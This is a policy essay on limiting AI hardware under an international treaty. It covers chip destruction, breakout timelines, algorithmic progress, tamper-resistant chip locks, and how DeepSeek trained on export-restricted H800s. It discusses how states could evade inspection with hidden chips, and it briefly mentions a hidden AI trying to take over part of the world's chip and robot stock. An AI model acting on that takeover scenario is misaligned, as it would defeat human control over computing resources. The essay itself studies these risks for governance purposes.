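
Scher and colleagues judge that if the parties decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for a breakout. They give no calculation for this estimate, and it depends on two conditions. The factories must be decommissioned along with the chips, since otherwise the delay shrinks to the time the factories need to fill an order. Algorithms must also stay roughly as they are, because better ones would let a state break out with fewer chips.

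Their draft treaty still allows chips. They think inspectors can track chips and verify their use, so the longer breakout time from destroying them all is not clearly worth losing every AI service. Letting members own and make chips also gives countries a reason to join, since the draft would deny chips to countries that stay out. They concede they may not have struck the best balance.

### From the register to the shredder

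The draft provides for destroying chips that their owners no longer want. Broken and surplus chips stay on the register as working until their destruction is certified, because otherwise a government could write off 10,000 chips as defective and repair them later. Owners may not destroy chips unsupervised, and they may not salvage or resell components without permission.

The draft leaves the method to an annex. It accepts making a chip permanently inoperable as an alternative to destroying it. Iran similarly disabled its Arak reactor in 2016 by filling the core with concrete. At a hypothetical rate of one chip every ten seconds, one shredder would destroy 100,000 chips in less than twelve days. Checking that the chips are genuine would be harder than destroying them, because a state could feed in dead ones with copied serial numbers. Inspectors could guard against this by switching on a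 random sample first.

Destroying chips achieves little if factories replace them. The draft therefore allows the Executive Council to cap annual production at a level that replaces ageing chips and permits modest growth. If chips last five years, a fifth of the stock needs replacing each year. The parties could release each new chip only against a destruction certificate for an old one, counting both in H100-equivalents so that faster chips could not replace slower ones one for one. They would also have to limit factory capacity, since a plant running at a tenth of its capacity could return to full output soon after a state withdrew. The draft is stricter about sales of chipmaking equipment than about sales of chips, and requires the Executive Council's unanimous approval for equipment sales, because a country could join, build up an industry and then leave.

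### Half the chips, twice the time

The effect of a partial cut is easy to calculate for a training run of fixed size. If C is the number of operations in the run, n the number of chips and v the useful speed of each, the run takes

T = C / (n × v).

For the 10²⁷ FLOP run used earlier, 200,000 H100-equivalents need 58 days, and half as many need 117.

| Chips left | Time for the run | Algorithmic progress that would cancel the cut |
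|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 58 days | – |
| 100,000 | 117 days | 8 months |
| 50,000 | 234 days | 15 months |
| 20,000 | 585 days | 25 months |

The last column assumes, as before, that algorithms improve threefold each year, though the draft's restrictions on research should slow this. In the earlier example of a monitored data centre without its backend network, other states had 15 weeks to respond. Halving the stock would give them about 24. A state rebuilding its capacity could make up the added time only with more chips or better algorithms, not by rehearsing or hiding cables.

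New production might quickly replace destroyed chips. Forethought quotes a supplement to Plan A in which the world's computing stock grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033. At that pace, a halved stock would recover in about five months. Destroying chips once, without capping production, would therefore achieve very little in a growing industry.

### What counts as surplus

Unwanted chips are hard to find. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that capital spending on AI is close to $1 trillion a year. Buying 100,000 H100s to destroy them would cost about $3.1 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, little more than a day of that spending.

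One possible definition of surplus covers only the chips that owners are ready to retire. Scher and colleagues put the life cycle of an AI chip at a few years, while Meta and Alphabet depreciated their servers over five and a half and six years respectively in their 2025 accounts. An old chip's value depends on the price of new ones. If the price of computing power keeps falling by 30 per cent a year, computing that cost $31,000 in 2025 will cost about $5,200 in 2030, and a five-year-old H100 should be worth no more than that.

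The old H100 may still be worth running. It draws 700 watts, which costs roughly $610 a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. New hardware of the same capacity would cost about $1,040 a year over five years, plus perhaps $140 a year for electricity if efficiency keeps improving by a third each year. An owner with spare power would keep the H100, but one whose grid connection is full would scrap it, because the same 700 watts could run new chips with four times the capacity. Voluntary retirement would therefore remove mainly the slowest and most power-hungry chips, whose loss would delay a breakout least.

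A broader definition of surplus would include chips that developers had been using to train frontier models, since a cap would end that work. But the same chips can serve users, and their owners would probably switch them to inference. Negotiators also could not treat all chips outside the leading developers as surplus. Epoch AI finds that most AI computing probably happens there, so destroying those chips would end other companies' services and leave intact the clusters most likely to be used for training.

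The only workable definition is probably political: the parties agree on a total and call everything above it surplus. The AI Futures Project lists such a scheme, "GPU Arms Control", among the alternatives to Plan A that it would like someone to work out in detail. Countries would limit either the number of chips they hold or the number they add, as in earlier arms reduction agreements.

### Battleships and nerve agents

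The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 defined surplus by capping the total tonnage of capital ships, the largest warships, at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The United States had first proposed scrapping 66 ships, built or unfinished, totaling almost 1.9 million tons. Scher and colleagues note that the final treaty required the powers to scrap dozens of ships, which it listed by name. Owners had six months to make a condemned ship unfit for war and eighteen to finish scrapping it.

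The scrapping worked, but the treaty made an exemption that let the United States and Japan each convert two unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers, which then seemed less important than battleships. Japan's two converted carriers later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. Chips spared for inference could likewise prove more useful for training than negotiators expect, particularly if reinforcement learning continues to rely on large numbers of generated answers.

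Japan left the treaty system at the end of 1936, laid down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, and commissioned it in December 1941. A single new ship took four years to build even with the shipyards intact. Chip factories work much faster, so a plan to destroy chips depends heavily on what happens to the factories.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, went further and banned an entire class of weapon. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors confirmed in 2023 that the last of these had been destroyed. The members also declared 97 production facilities, most of which they have verifiably destroyed. Destroying chips should take less time than those 26 years, because shredding silicon is much faster than safely burning or neutralising nerve agents.

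Syria's record under the Chemical Weapons Convention is more worrying. It joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, yet international investigators held its government responsible for a sarin attack in April 2017. Inspectors had verified the destruction of what Syria declared, but that did not prove it had declared everything.

In both precedents, destruction also eventually saved the owners money, because battleships were expensive to run and old nerve agents had no civilian use. Chips lack this advantage because an old accelerator can still make money for its owner.

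### Building up or holding back

Plan A would instead let the world's computing capacity grow about a hundredfold by the start of 2033, while regulators held back algorithmic progress. The argument is that this would be safer because developers with abundant hardware can use very large models that reason step by step in readable text. With less hardware, they would have to get the same ability from smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people cannot read. Forethought proposes banning new data centres and chip factories and letting capabilities rise slowly through software, but it accepts that growth through hardware is probably safer and calls this the main drawback of its proposal.

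The objection to keeping surplus hardware is that it becomes "dry tinder" if the deal collapses, because the extra computing power would greatly shorten an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project's best estimate in July 2026 was that an intelligence explosion would take six times as long with a tenth of the computing capacity, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8. On that estimate, destroying a modest share of the hardware would do little to reduce the danger, since halving the stock would make the explosion take only about 1.7 times as long.

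The danger from a build-up of hardware depends on what would have happened without it. Forethought reasons that if AI is already 99 per cent likely to cause human extinction, a much faster collapse adds little to the risk. If the risk is nearer 10 per cent because a shortage of computing power would have kept progress gradual, the build-up could create a new danger. The build-up also gives more companies and countries enough hardware to start a dangerous race.

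Forethought's most persuasive argument is about which approach to try first. Parties that begin by restricting hardware can build more later if they need it, although this takes time. Parties that begin by building would have to destroy huge numbers of data centres and factories if verification failed, after companies and whole economies had come to depend on them. Forethought cites Nvidia's successful lobbying against American export controls on its chips as a small example of the resistance to expect. Plan A's threat of mutual destruction would face the same reluctance.

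Restricting hardware has its own weakness, because software leaks and a hidden project can copy a better algorithm far more easily than a data centre. Forethought suggests tightening security and favouring algorithms that work well only on very large clusters or on the authorised projects' particular chips. The AI Futures Project says that a version of Plan A that mainly limited computing capacity would be easier to enforce than the version it published.

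### Plan S and the hidden stock

The AI Futures Project uses the name Plan S for an indefinite halt to all frontier progress, intended to last at least a few years. A halt does not have to involve destroying anything, and Scher and colleagues' draft, for example, keeps the chips. But in an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one reader proposed a version that would dismantle the whole supply chain. The United States, its allies and China would destroy a large share of existing chips, the most advanced factories, the EUV machines and the equipment for building them, and would disperse the engineering teams so that their shared knowledge faded. The reader expected a race restarted from there to take 10 to 20 years to produce cutting-edge AI again, in line with the decade or more that Scher and colleagues suggest.

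A member of the AI Futures Project replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but raised a concern about secret projects. One with 100,000 chips gains little while everyone else has millions, but it might be the only serious AI project left if the world had dismantled its computing industry. If negotiations stalled for a decade, it could improve its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold and come within a few years of automating AI research.

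Hidden chips matter more as the agreed cut gets deeper. Suppose that a state owns a million H100-equivalents and has hidden 50,000 of them. If it agrees to keep 500,000, it will have 550,000, which is 10 per cent too many. If it agrees to keep 100,000, it will have 150,000, which is 50 per cent too many. If everyone agrees to keep none, its 50,000 hidden chips could finish the 10²⁷ run in under eight months, with no legal cluster to compete against. Counting errors this large are easy to imagine, since two public estimates of Huawei's chip production in 2025 differed by 50 per cent.

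The reader was less worried about secret projects, because governments that had destroyed their own EUV machines would clearly be serious. They would be unlikely to cheat and very likely to bomb anyone who did. The reader put the chance that spies would find a secret project at over 70 per cent, and added that its chips would wear out after about five years and could not be replaced. Under Plan A, by contrast, a hidden AI could try to take over part of a huge legal stock of chips and robots. The 70 per cent figure is a guess, and even if it is right, there is up to a 30 per cent chance that spies would miss the project.

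According to Zvi, the AI Futures Project does not recommend Plan S, because it expects such a halt to be unstable and hard to get governments to accept. Dismantling the supply chain would make instability less dangerous, since a collapse of the agreement would leave everyone years from the frontier, but it would also make governments harder to persuade. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks that attempting it might produce evidence alarming enough to move world leaders to Plan S. By 2033, though, leaders who also wanted to remove the hardware would have about a hundred times as much of it to destroy.

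## The case against relying on physical delay

Sceptics doubt that physical delay is worth what it would cost the owners of AI hardware. Some think inspection and a credible threat could stop a violator without it. Others expect better algorithms to gradually shorten the delay, or doubt that engineers can build the necessary hardware in time.

### Enforcement without delay

Scher and colleagues leave existing chips in place because they are optimistic that strong verification, backed by the political will to enforce it, could stop a rogue state from building superintelligence.

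On this view, deterrence works by discouraging governments from quitting in the first place. A government that expects others to catch and stop it gains nothing by trying, whether reassembly takes one week or seven. If it expects nobody to act, a longer reassembly only delays its success. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that leaders alarmed enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be alarmed enough to enforce the restraint on others. Barnett, who co-authored the MIRI draft, recommends that governments track existing chips, keep the supply chain concentrated, develop monitoring devices, follow AI capabilities and begin diplomacy with rivals, none of which involves dismantling a working cluster.

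Defenders of delay can reply that other states need time to agree on a response and carry it out. In the earlier examples with an eight-week run, those states had nine weeks if the monitored data centre kept its networks and 15 if it had lost its backend. The extra six weeks are decisive for a coalition that needs twelve weeks to act, but make no difference to one that needs three or one that will never act. They also give leaders a chance to try sanctions before considering force against a nuclear power.

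The response has to come before the run ends, because nobody can reliably recall a finished model. The weights of the largest open models take about one terabyte, and Barnett points out that ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. No known method would let a state prove that it had deleted them all. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so a strike that came a day late might destroy the data centre but leave copies of the model elsewhere.

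### A year's training in two weeks

The time available for a response also shrinks as algorithms improve. If a stock of chips needs a time T₀ for a training run when the cap begins, and the computation required falls by a factor a each year, then after t years the run takes

T = T₀ / aᵗ.

Suppose the run initially takes twelve months and a is 3, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use. The table shows the results for a monitored data centre. It uses the same invented reassembly times as before (one week with the networks intact, seven weeks without the backend network) and assumes that other states notice at once.

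| Years into the cap | Length of the run | Time to respond, networks intact | Time to respond, backend removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 53 weeks | 59 weeks |
| 1 | 4 months | 18 weeks | 24 weeks |
| 2 | 6 weeks | 7 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 3 | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 9 weeks |

The six weeks gained by removing the backend do not shrink as algorithms improve. They add about a tenth to the time for a response at first and triple it after three years. Faster algorithms by themselves therefore make physical delay more valuable.

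Sceptics argue more convincingly that the state no longer needs the whole cluster. After three years, a twenty-seventh of the chips could complete the run in the original twelve months. Smaller stockpiles of spare parts would also be enough. In the example of switches stored abroad, a state with hidden spares could start 19 weeks earlier than one waiting for a delivery. Starting early on part of the cluster would finish the run sooner if the spares cover more than T / (T + 19) of the chips, where T is the number of weeks the run takes on the whole cluster. For a twelve-month run, that share is 73 per cent. Three years later it is 9 per cent, so inspectors would have to find a stockpile about an eighth as large.

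Eventually the state might not need to reassemble anything, because a single rack could be enough. Limits on the links between racks would then be irrelevant. On Lucid Computing's figures, one rack would take 110 years to perform a training run of 10²⁷ operations. If the computation needed to match that run's result falls threefold a year, then by the middle of the cap's fifth year the rack could match it in about one year, provided that the model fits in the rack's memory.

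### How fast the requirement falls

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covers models from 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the long first phase of training. Several newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compares models of similar capability and finds a median of about ten, but individual results range from 2 to 400 and its authors consider the method quite unreliable. The highest range, 16 to 60, is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later phases of training. Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thinks this is an overestimate but agrees that three is too low.

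Some sources still give lower figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives roughly two to six, based on a 2024 study, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates between about three and four. The differences become very large when compounded over three years.

| Source of the rate | Yearly reduction in computation | A 12-month run after three years |
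|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 times | 2 weeks |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 9 hours |
| MIRI, range | 16 to 60 times | 2 hours to 2 minutes |

The estimates that imply a two-minute training run are too weak to plan around. They rest on few models, and developers tune their models to the tests that researchers use to compare them. Some of the measured gains also come from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities for 3 per cent of the training computation. Because distillation requires a larger model to learn from, it could help a state reproduce a model that already exists, but would be much less use for building one more capable than any before it. The fastest rates therefore probably overstate the danger from a state trying to build a model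 beyond the frontier.

A more fundamental doubt is that the gains may have depended on larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the paper's experiments, as Epoch AI reports them, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the pattern holds for larger models, much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from increasing the size of training runs, which a cap would prevent. However, the experiments ended at 10¹⁸ operations, and the paper extrapolates to runs 100,000 times larger.

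During a cap, researchers could also collect ideas whose full benefit appears only in a large run, and the first large run might be the breakout itself. The state would be taking a risk, since many methods that work in small tests fail at scale, but it could gain several years of progress at once.

Even without a breakout, algorithmic progress can jump. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer cut the required computation 7.2-fold, equal to almost two years of progress at a threefold annual rate. A discovery of that size would shorten a twelve-month training run to about seven weeks, and it might come with little warning.

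Automation could speed up the decline. AI systems already do part of the research at leading developers, and in August 2026 Barnett described the companies as racing to automate AI research and development. AI systems doing research need inference rather than training, so the chips that a cap leaves in service could do this work. Progress would then accelerate only if doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency, so that each round of improvement speeds up the next. Epoch AI finds that estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. The newsletter's author thinks a runaway acceleration is less likely than not, because better methods may still need larger training runs to produce gains, but puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in a single year at around 15 per cent.

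### Slowing the decline or keeping up with it

The draft agreement addresses this by restricting the research. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, few enough to cover with regular interviews and whistleblower programmes. Inspectors would also check that the still-permitted medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

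Even partly successful restrictions could add more delay than removing cables. If they reduced the yearly factor from 3 to 1.5, the twelve-month run would take about 15 weeks after three years instead of two weeks. The 13-week difference is more than twice the delay that removing the backend adds in the example.

But research is harder to inspect than a switch rack. Barnett expects other states to notice if a government recruits leading researchers into a secret programme, but warns that a state unwilling to open its military data centres may also refuse access to classified research. Interviews with people would reveal little once AI systems did most of the research.

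The parties could also tighten the limits as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a training run fell to a third each year, keeping the run at twelve months would require cutting the chip stock to a third each year as well, leaving about 7,400 of 200,000 chips after three years. More efficient models might let the remaining chips serve more users, but probably not enough to make up for that loss. The parties could instead keep the chips and link them in smaller groups, but the first threefold cut would reduce a 72-chip rack to groups of 24, fewer than the 32 chips needed to hold the largest model that Lucid would permit.

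Existing rules suggest that governments would struggle to keep up such a schedule. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. According to Ansari, the Act allows regulators to update this threshold but contains no formula for doing so, and one group of researchers has recommended raising it tenfold. Limits on training hardware would also not cover any gains from running an existing model for longer on each problem.

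### Locks that are not ready

Physical delay could last longer if the chips themselves blocked prohibited training runs, but the technology is immature. Ansari sorts the proposed mechanisms into four levels of readiness. Governments could use on-site inspections and power monitoring now. A treaty would most need meters that count a chip's operations, cryptographic proof of what the chip has trained, and hardware off-switches, all of which still require research and development. Built-in limits on a chip's links to other chips are in the lowest category, "speculative".

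Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip meters, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. If the computation needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, it would fall by a factor of about 420 to 6,600 over those five and a half to eight years. By the time locks designed for today's largest training runs were in place, much smaller runs might therefore have become dangerous.

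The locks would also have to withstand attack by their owner. As Ansari quotes it, the RAND report that introduced the Fixed Set, co-written by Lennart Heim, calls for more research on keeping such mechanisms secure "in the physical possession of an adversary". It also cautions that the existing security features in Nvidia's chips do not protect against physical attack. Nvidia built those features for cloud data centres where several customers share the hardware, whereas under a treaty the data centre's operator might be the attacker. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also lists resistance to well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, as an open problem, along with cost, lead time and the variety of chips and networks that a mechanism would have to fit.

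Ansari replies that hardware does not have to be tamper-proof. A state laboratory can open a chip and rewire it with an ion beam, but only one chip at a time. At one chip a day each, 20 laboratories would take almost 14 years to unlock 100,000 chips. Ansari worries more about a backdoor added during design or manufacture, which could compromise a whole production run, and concludes that a treaty needs hardware on which tampering leaves evidence. That standard is adequate against secret cheating, but in an open breakout the lock helps only if it takes a long time to break.

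The immaturity of on-chip locks is a good reason to begin with simpler measures, such as removing switches from racks, but it does not show that physical delay is useless. A removed switch has no software for a state to subvert, and technicians could start removing switches as soon as the parties agreed.

### What each side would have to show

Those who would rely on enforcement alone need to show that other states could agree on a response and carry it out before a training run with no physical delay finished. In the example, those states would have three weeks by the third year. An agreed list of triggers and responses, tested in joint exercises, would be better evidence than an expectation that frightened leaders will act. The erosion argument applies to enforcement as well as physical delay, because faster algorithms also shorten the time for enforcement and let smaller, less visible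 clusters complete a dangerous run.

Advocates of delay have to show that a state could not finish a training run on whatever part of the cluster it could restore quickly or had kept hidden. They also have to estimate how much more that part could do as algorithms improved, and plan how to tighten the measures before it could complete the run. Finally, they have to explain why governments that would not act within three weeks would act within nine.

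Both cases depend on how fast algorithms would improve if training runs stopped growing. Researchers cannot determine this from existing data, because the largest runs grew throughout the period they have studied. Epoch AI suggests repeating, at larger scales, the experiments on the origin of algorithmic progress, and observing how progress changes when researchers are short of computing power.

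## Do slower links prevent frontier training? Nvidia's export chips for China

No state has run its data centres under an interconnect limit, so nobody has directly tested whether slower links prevent frontier training. The closest test began in October 2022, when the United States restricted AI chip exports to China based partly on the speed of the chips' links. Nvidia responded with chips that computed as fast as before but exchanged data more slowly. In 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a leading model, DeepSeek-V3, on about 2,000 of them.

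### A threshold of 600 gigabytes a second

The link threshold appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export rules. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China, which the bureau would normally refuse, if it met two conditions at once. Its links to chips other than memory had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions together. It also had to have a computing score of at least 4,800, where

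score = trillions of operations a second × number of bits in each operation.

An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes a second. It barely met both conditions, so Nvidia only had to reduce one of these figures slightly. Within about a month the company was offering the A800, which had the same computing power but links of 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it made an export version of the H100, the H800, with links of 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. Figures from DeepSeek's engineers imply that the H800 has a peak of about 988 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the same as the H100.

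The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" fast links, so Nvidia could not comply by slowing the links with a setting that buyers could reverse. In this respect, the H800's link limit resembled the deepest kind of interconnect limit, which is built into the chip.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped link speed as a criterion. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some chips outside the 2022 rule could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones. Any data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slow its links. To stop buyers from combining many small chips instead, the bureau also limited performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

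Nvidia's next export chip, the H20, had the H100's full link speed but only about 15 per cent of its computing power. Its score of 2,368 was just below 2,400, where a lower tier of the new controls began. A chip with a score above 1,600 could also fall into that tier if its density reached 3.2, but the H20's density was about 2.9.

| Chip | Computing score | Links inside a server, both directions | Licence needed for China, 2022 rule | Licence needed for China, 2023 rule |
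|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 gigabytes/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 gigabytes/s | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 gigabytes/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 gigabytes/s | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 gigabytes/s | No | Not until April 2025 |

The 2023 rule could not recall the H800s that Chinese companies had already bought. The bureau defended the short notice it had given in 2022 by saying that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up on chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. A government can surprise foreign buyers with an export rule, but the parties to a treaty negotiate for months or years and could buy fast equipment in that time.

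### DeepSeek's cluster

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, and presents its results as comparable to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models at the time.

The cluster had 256 servers with eight chips each. Inside a server, the chips exchanged data over NVLink, Nvidia's own type of link. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts its speed at 200 gigabytes a second in each direction, of which about 160 were achievable in practice. Between servers, each chip had its own 400-gigabit network card, which could send 50 gigabytes a second in theory and about 40 in practice. The cards used InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. A chip could therefore exchange data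 about four times as fast with chips in its own server as with chips in other servers.

The model's structure required heavy traffic over both kinds of link. Most of its layers contain 256 "experts", small sub-networks that specialise in different tokens, plus one that processes every token. Each token goes to eight of the 256. Because DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, a token's intermediate results had to travel to its experts and back in each of these layers. Without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing.

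### Four ways round the slow links

The DeepSeek engineers' first step was to avoid tensor parallelism, the method that depends most on fast links inside a server. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic of every layer and have to combine their partial results each time. Zhao and colleagues say this was inefficient on the H800's reduced NVLink. The engineers instead used pipeline parallelism, with the layers split into 16 blocks, and saved enough memory elsewhere to train without tensor parallelism.

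They also limited which servers a token could visit. If its eight experts were on eight different servers, the sending chip would have to transmit eight copies over InfiniBand. DeepSeek built a rule into the model that confined each token to experts on at most four servers. The transfer then worked in three steps:

1. The sending chip transmits one copy over InfiniBand to each of the chosen servers.
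2. The chip that receives it passes it on over NVLink to whichever of its neighbours hold the selected experts.
3. The experts process the token and return their results by the same route.

This arrangement puts as much traffic as possible on the faster links. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calculates that a token could use about three experts on each server, or 13 in all, without NVLink becoming the bottleneck, although the model uses only eight.

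The third measure overlapped the remaining communication with calculation. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs the forward pass of one small batch of text with the backward pass of another. While the chips calculate for one batch, data for the other is in transit, and then the two swap roles. The schedule also feeds batches into the chain of blocks from both ends, so that fewer chips stand idle at the beginning and end of a step. This requires the chips to store two copies of the model's weights.

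Finally, DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic and for the data it sent to the experts. Compared with the usual 16 bits, this halved the outgoing traffic and in theory doubled the speed of calculation. DeepSeek kept the results coming back from the experts at 16 bits to preserve accuracy. In tests on two smaller models, the 8-bit version's training error differed from the 16-bit version's by less than 0.25 per cent.

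Each training step took just under 20 seconds, and the chips were idle for about two of those seconds. The main phase of training used 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 chips. Later phases brought the total to 2.788 million. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, training cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and test runs.

### What the slower links cost

There is no direct measure of how much sooner the run would have finished on H100s, because nobody has published the same run on unrestricted chips. DeepSeek compared two layouts for the network between its servers and found that training speeds differed by about 0.1 per cent, but both tests used H800s.

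The available figures suggest that slower links reduced DeepSeek's training efficiency only modestly. Its chips ran at about 44 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained on H100s with full-speed links. The comparison is rough, because Meta trained a dense model in 16-bit arithmetic, while DeepSeek trained a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek also used 8-bit arithmetic, which made it easier to reach a high share of the 16-bit peak. Still, a severe communication bottleneck would probably have made DeepSeek's figure much lower.

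During training, DeepSeek reserved up to 20 of each H800's 132 processing units for handling data traffic. Freeing all 20 would have given the run about 18 per cent more units for computing. Faster NVLink would not have freed all of them, because much of their work was moving data to and from the InfiniBand network, and an H100 cluster would have had to do that work too.

The slower links also required extra engineering, which the running time does not reflect. DeepSeek had to write specialised software, some of it in Nvidia's low-level instruction language, and design the model around the network. A less skilled team might have lost far more than 18 per cent. However, DeepSeek has since published parts of this software, so other developers can reuse them.

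Much of the engineering addressed the InfiniBand links between servers, a bottleneck that the export rule did not create. The four-server limit reduces InfiniBand traffic, and DualPipe hides delays that come mainly from InfiniBand. Zhao and colleagues describe the eight network cards in each server as compensation for the slower NVLink, but Nvidia's standard H100 servers have the same number of cards at the same speed. A developer with H100s would have faced the same bottleneck and could have benefited from most of the same methods. Of DeepSeek's four measures, only avoiding tensor parallelism directly addresses the slower NVLink.

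A shortage of chips may have held DeepSeek back more than slow links did. Its network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues say that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. That is about one per cent of the number in xAI's Colossus. The run shows that a developer could match the leading models of late 2024 with H800s, but it was too small to test how well these methods would work on a cluster a hundred times as large.

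### Chinese training since then

Later Chinese models did not provide a cleaner test, because their developers obtained chips with full-speed links in several ways. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) found that Chinese developers still trained overwhelmingly on American hardware. Huawei's Ascend chips, the main domestic alternative, were scarce and ran on less reliable software. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) reported that DeepSeek tried to train a new model on Huawei chips at the authorities' insistence and failed because of persistent technical problems.

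The H20 was one legal source of fast links. Matching the peak speed of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would take about 13,700 H20s, which would fit in the 16,384-chip network that DeepSeek had designed. In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the US government now required a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed, so link speed was a criterion again. That August, the committee listed link speed, processing performance, performance density and memory bandwidth as the four measures that the bureau was already using.

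The committee did not think limits on individual chips were enough. It proposed selling China only chips slightly better than those China could make in quantity, and keeping China's total computing power below a tenth of America's. IFP's analysis of the B30A, an export chip Nvidia was planning, also suggests that limits on individual chips are not enough. The B30A was expected to deliver half the performance of Nvidia's best chip at half the price. Buyers could connect twice as many B30As to build an equally powerful training cluster, which IFP estimated would cost only about 20 per cent more than one built from the unrestricted chip.

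Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies. The chips never entered China, so controls on shipments to China did not stop this.

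Washington meanwhile relaxed its controls on direct sales, agreeing in 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an H100 with more memory and the same 900-gigabyte links. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the bureau's head had pressed staff to approve the sales faster. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from this generation in the third quarter of its 2026 reporting, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If the chips cost about $31,000 each, as an H100 did in 2025, that would be around 77,000 chips, almost 38 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Nvidia had stopped shipping them by mid-November 2026.

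The newest American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres anywhere now need a licence to use advanced American chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Exporters also need a licence to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for certain American-owned customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to align controls on remote access with those on physical shipments. The rule's main changes concern who uses the chips and where, and don't set a new limit on link speed.

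### The gap between the H800 and a treaty limit

The U.S. export rule behind the H800 slowed the links inside a server but not the network between servers, the reverse of what the treaty proposals would do. A Chinese company still trained a leading model on the chip, which sometimes makes it an attractive example for critics of interconnect limits, but the company was not working under the limits the treaties propose.

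The size of the restriction differs even more. Nvidia cut the H800's NVLink by a factor of 900 / 400 = 2.25, and the A800's by 1.5. Each of DeepSeek's chips could still send 50 gigabytes a second to other servers. Lucid Computing's cap would leave each chip about 1.7 megabytes a second, so the reduction is

50,000,000,000 / 1,740,000 ≈ 29,000 times.

The limits from Sarbakysh and Moskvin and from Scher and Thiergart are even tighter. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 were trained under such limits, with each group of chips holding a whole copy of the model and exchanging one 1.34-terabyte gradient at every step. DeepSeek processed about 63 million tokens a step, so the main phase of training took roughly 235,000 steps.

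| Limit | Rate out of the group, per chip | Reduction from DeepSeek's network | Time to send all the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's H800 cluster | 50 gigabytes/s | None | Whole run took 54 days |
| Lucid Computing | 1.7 megabytes/s | 29,000 times | 80 years |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 500 kilobytes/s | 100,000 times | Two A100s cannot hold the model |
| Scher and Thiergart | 1 kilobyte/s | 51 million times | 80,000 years |

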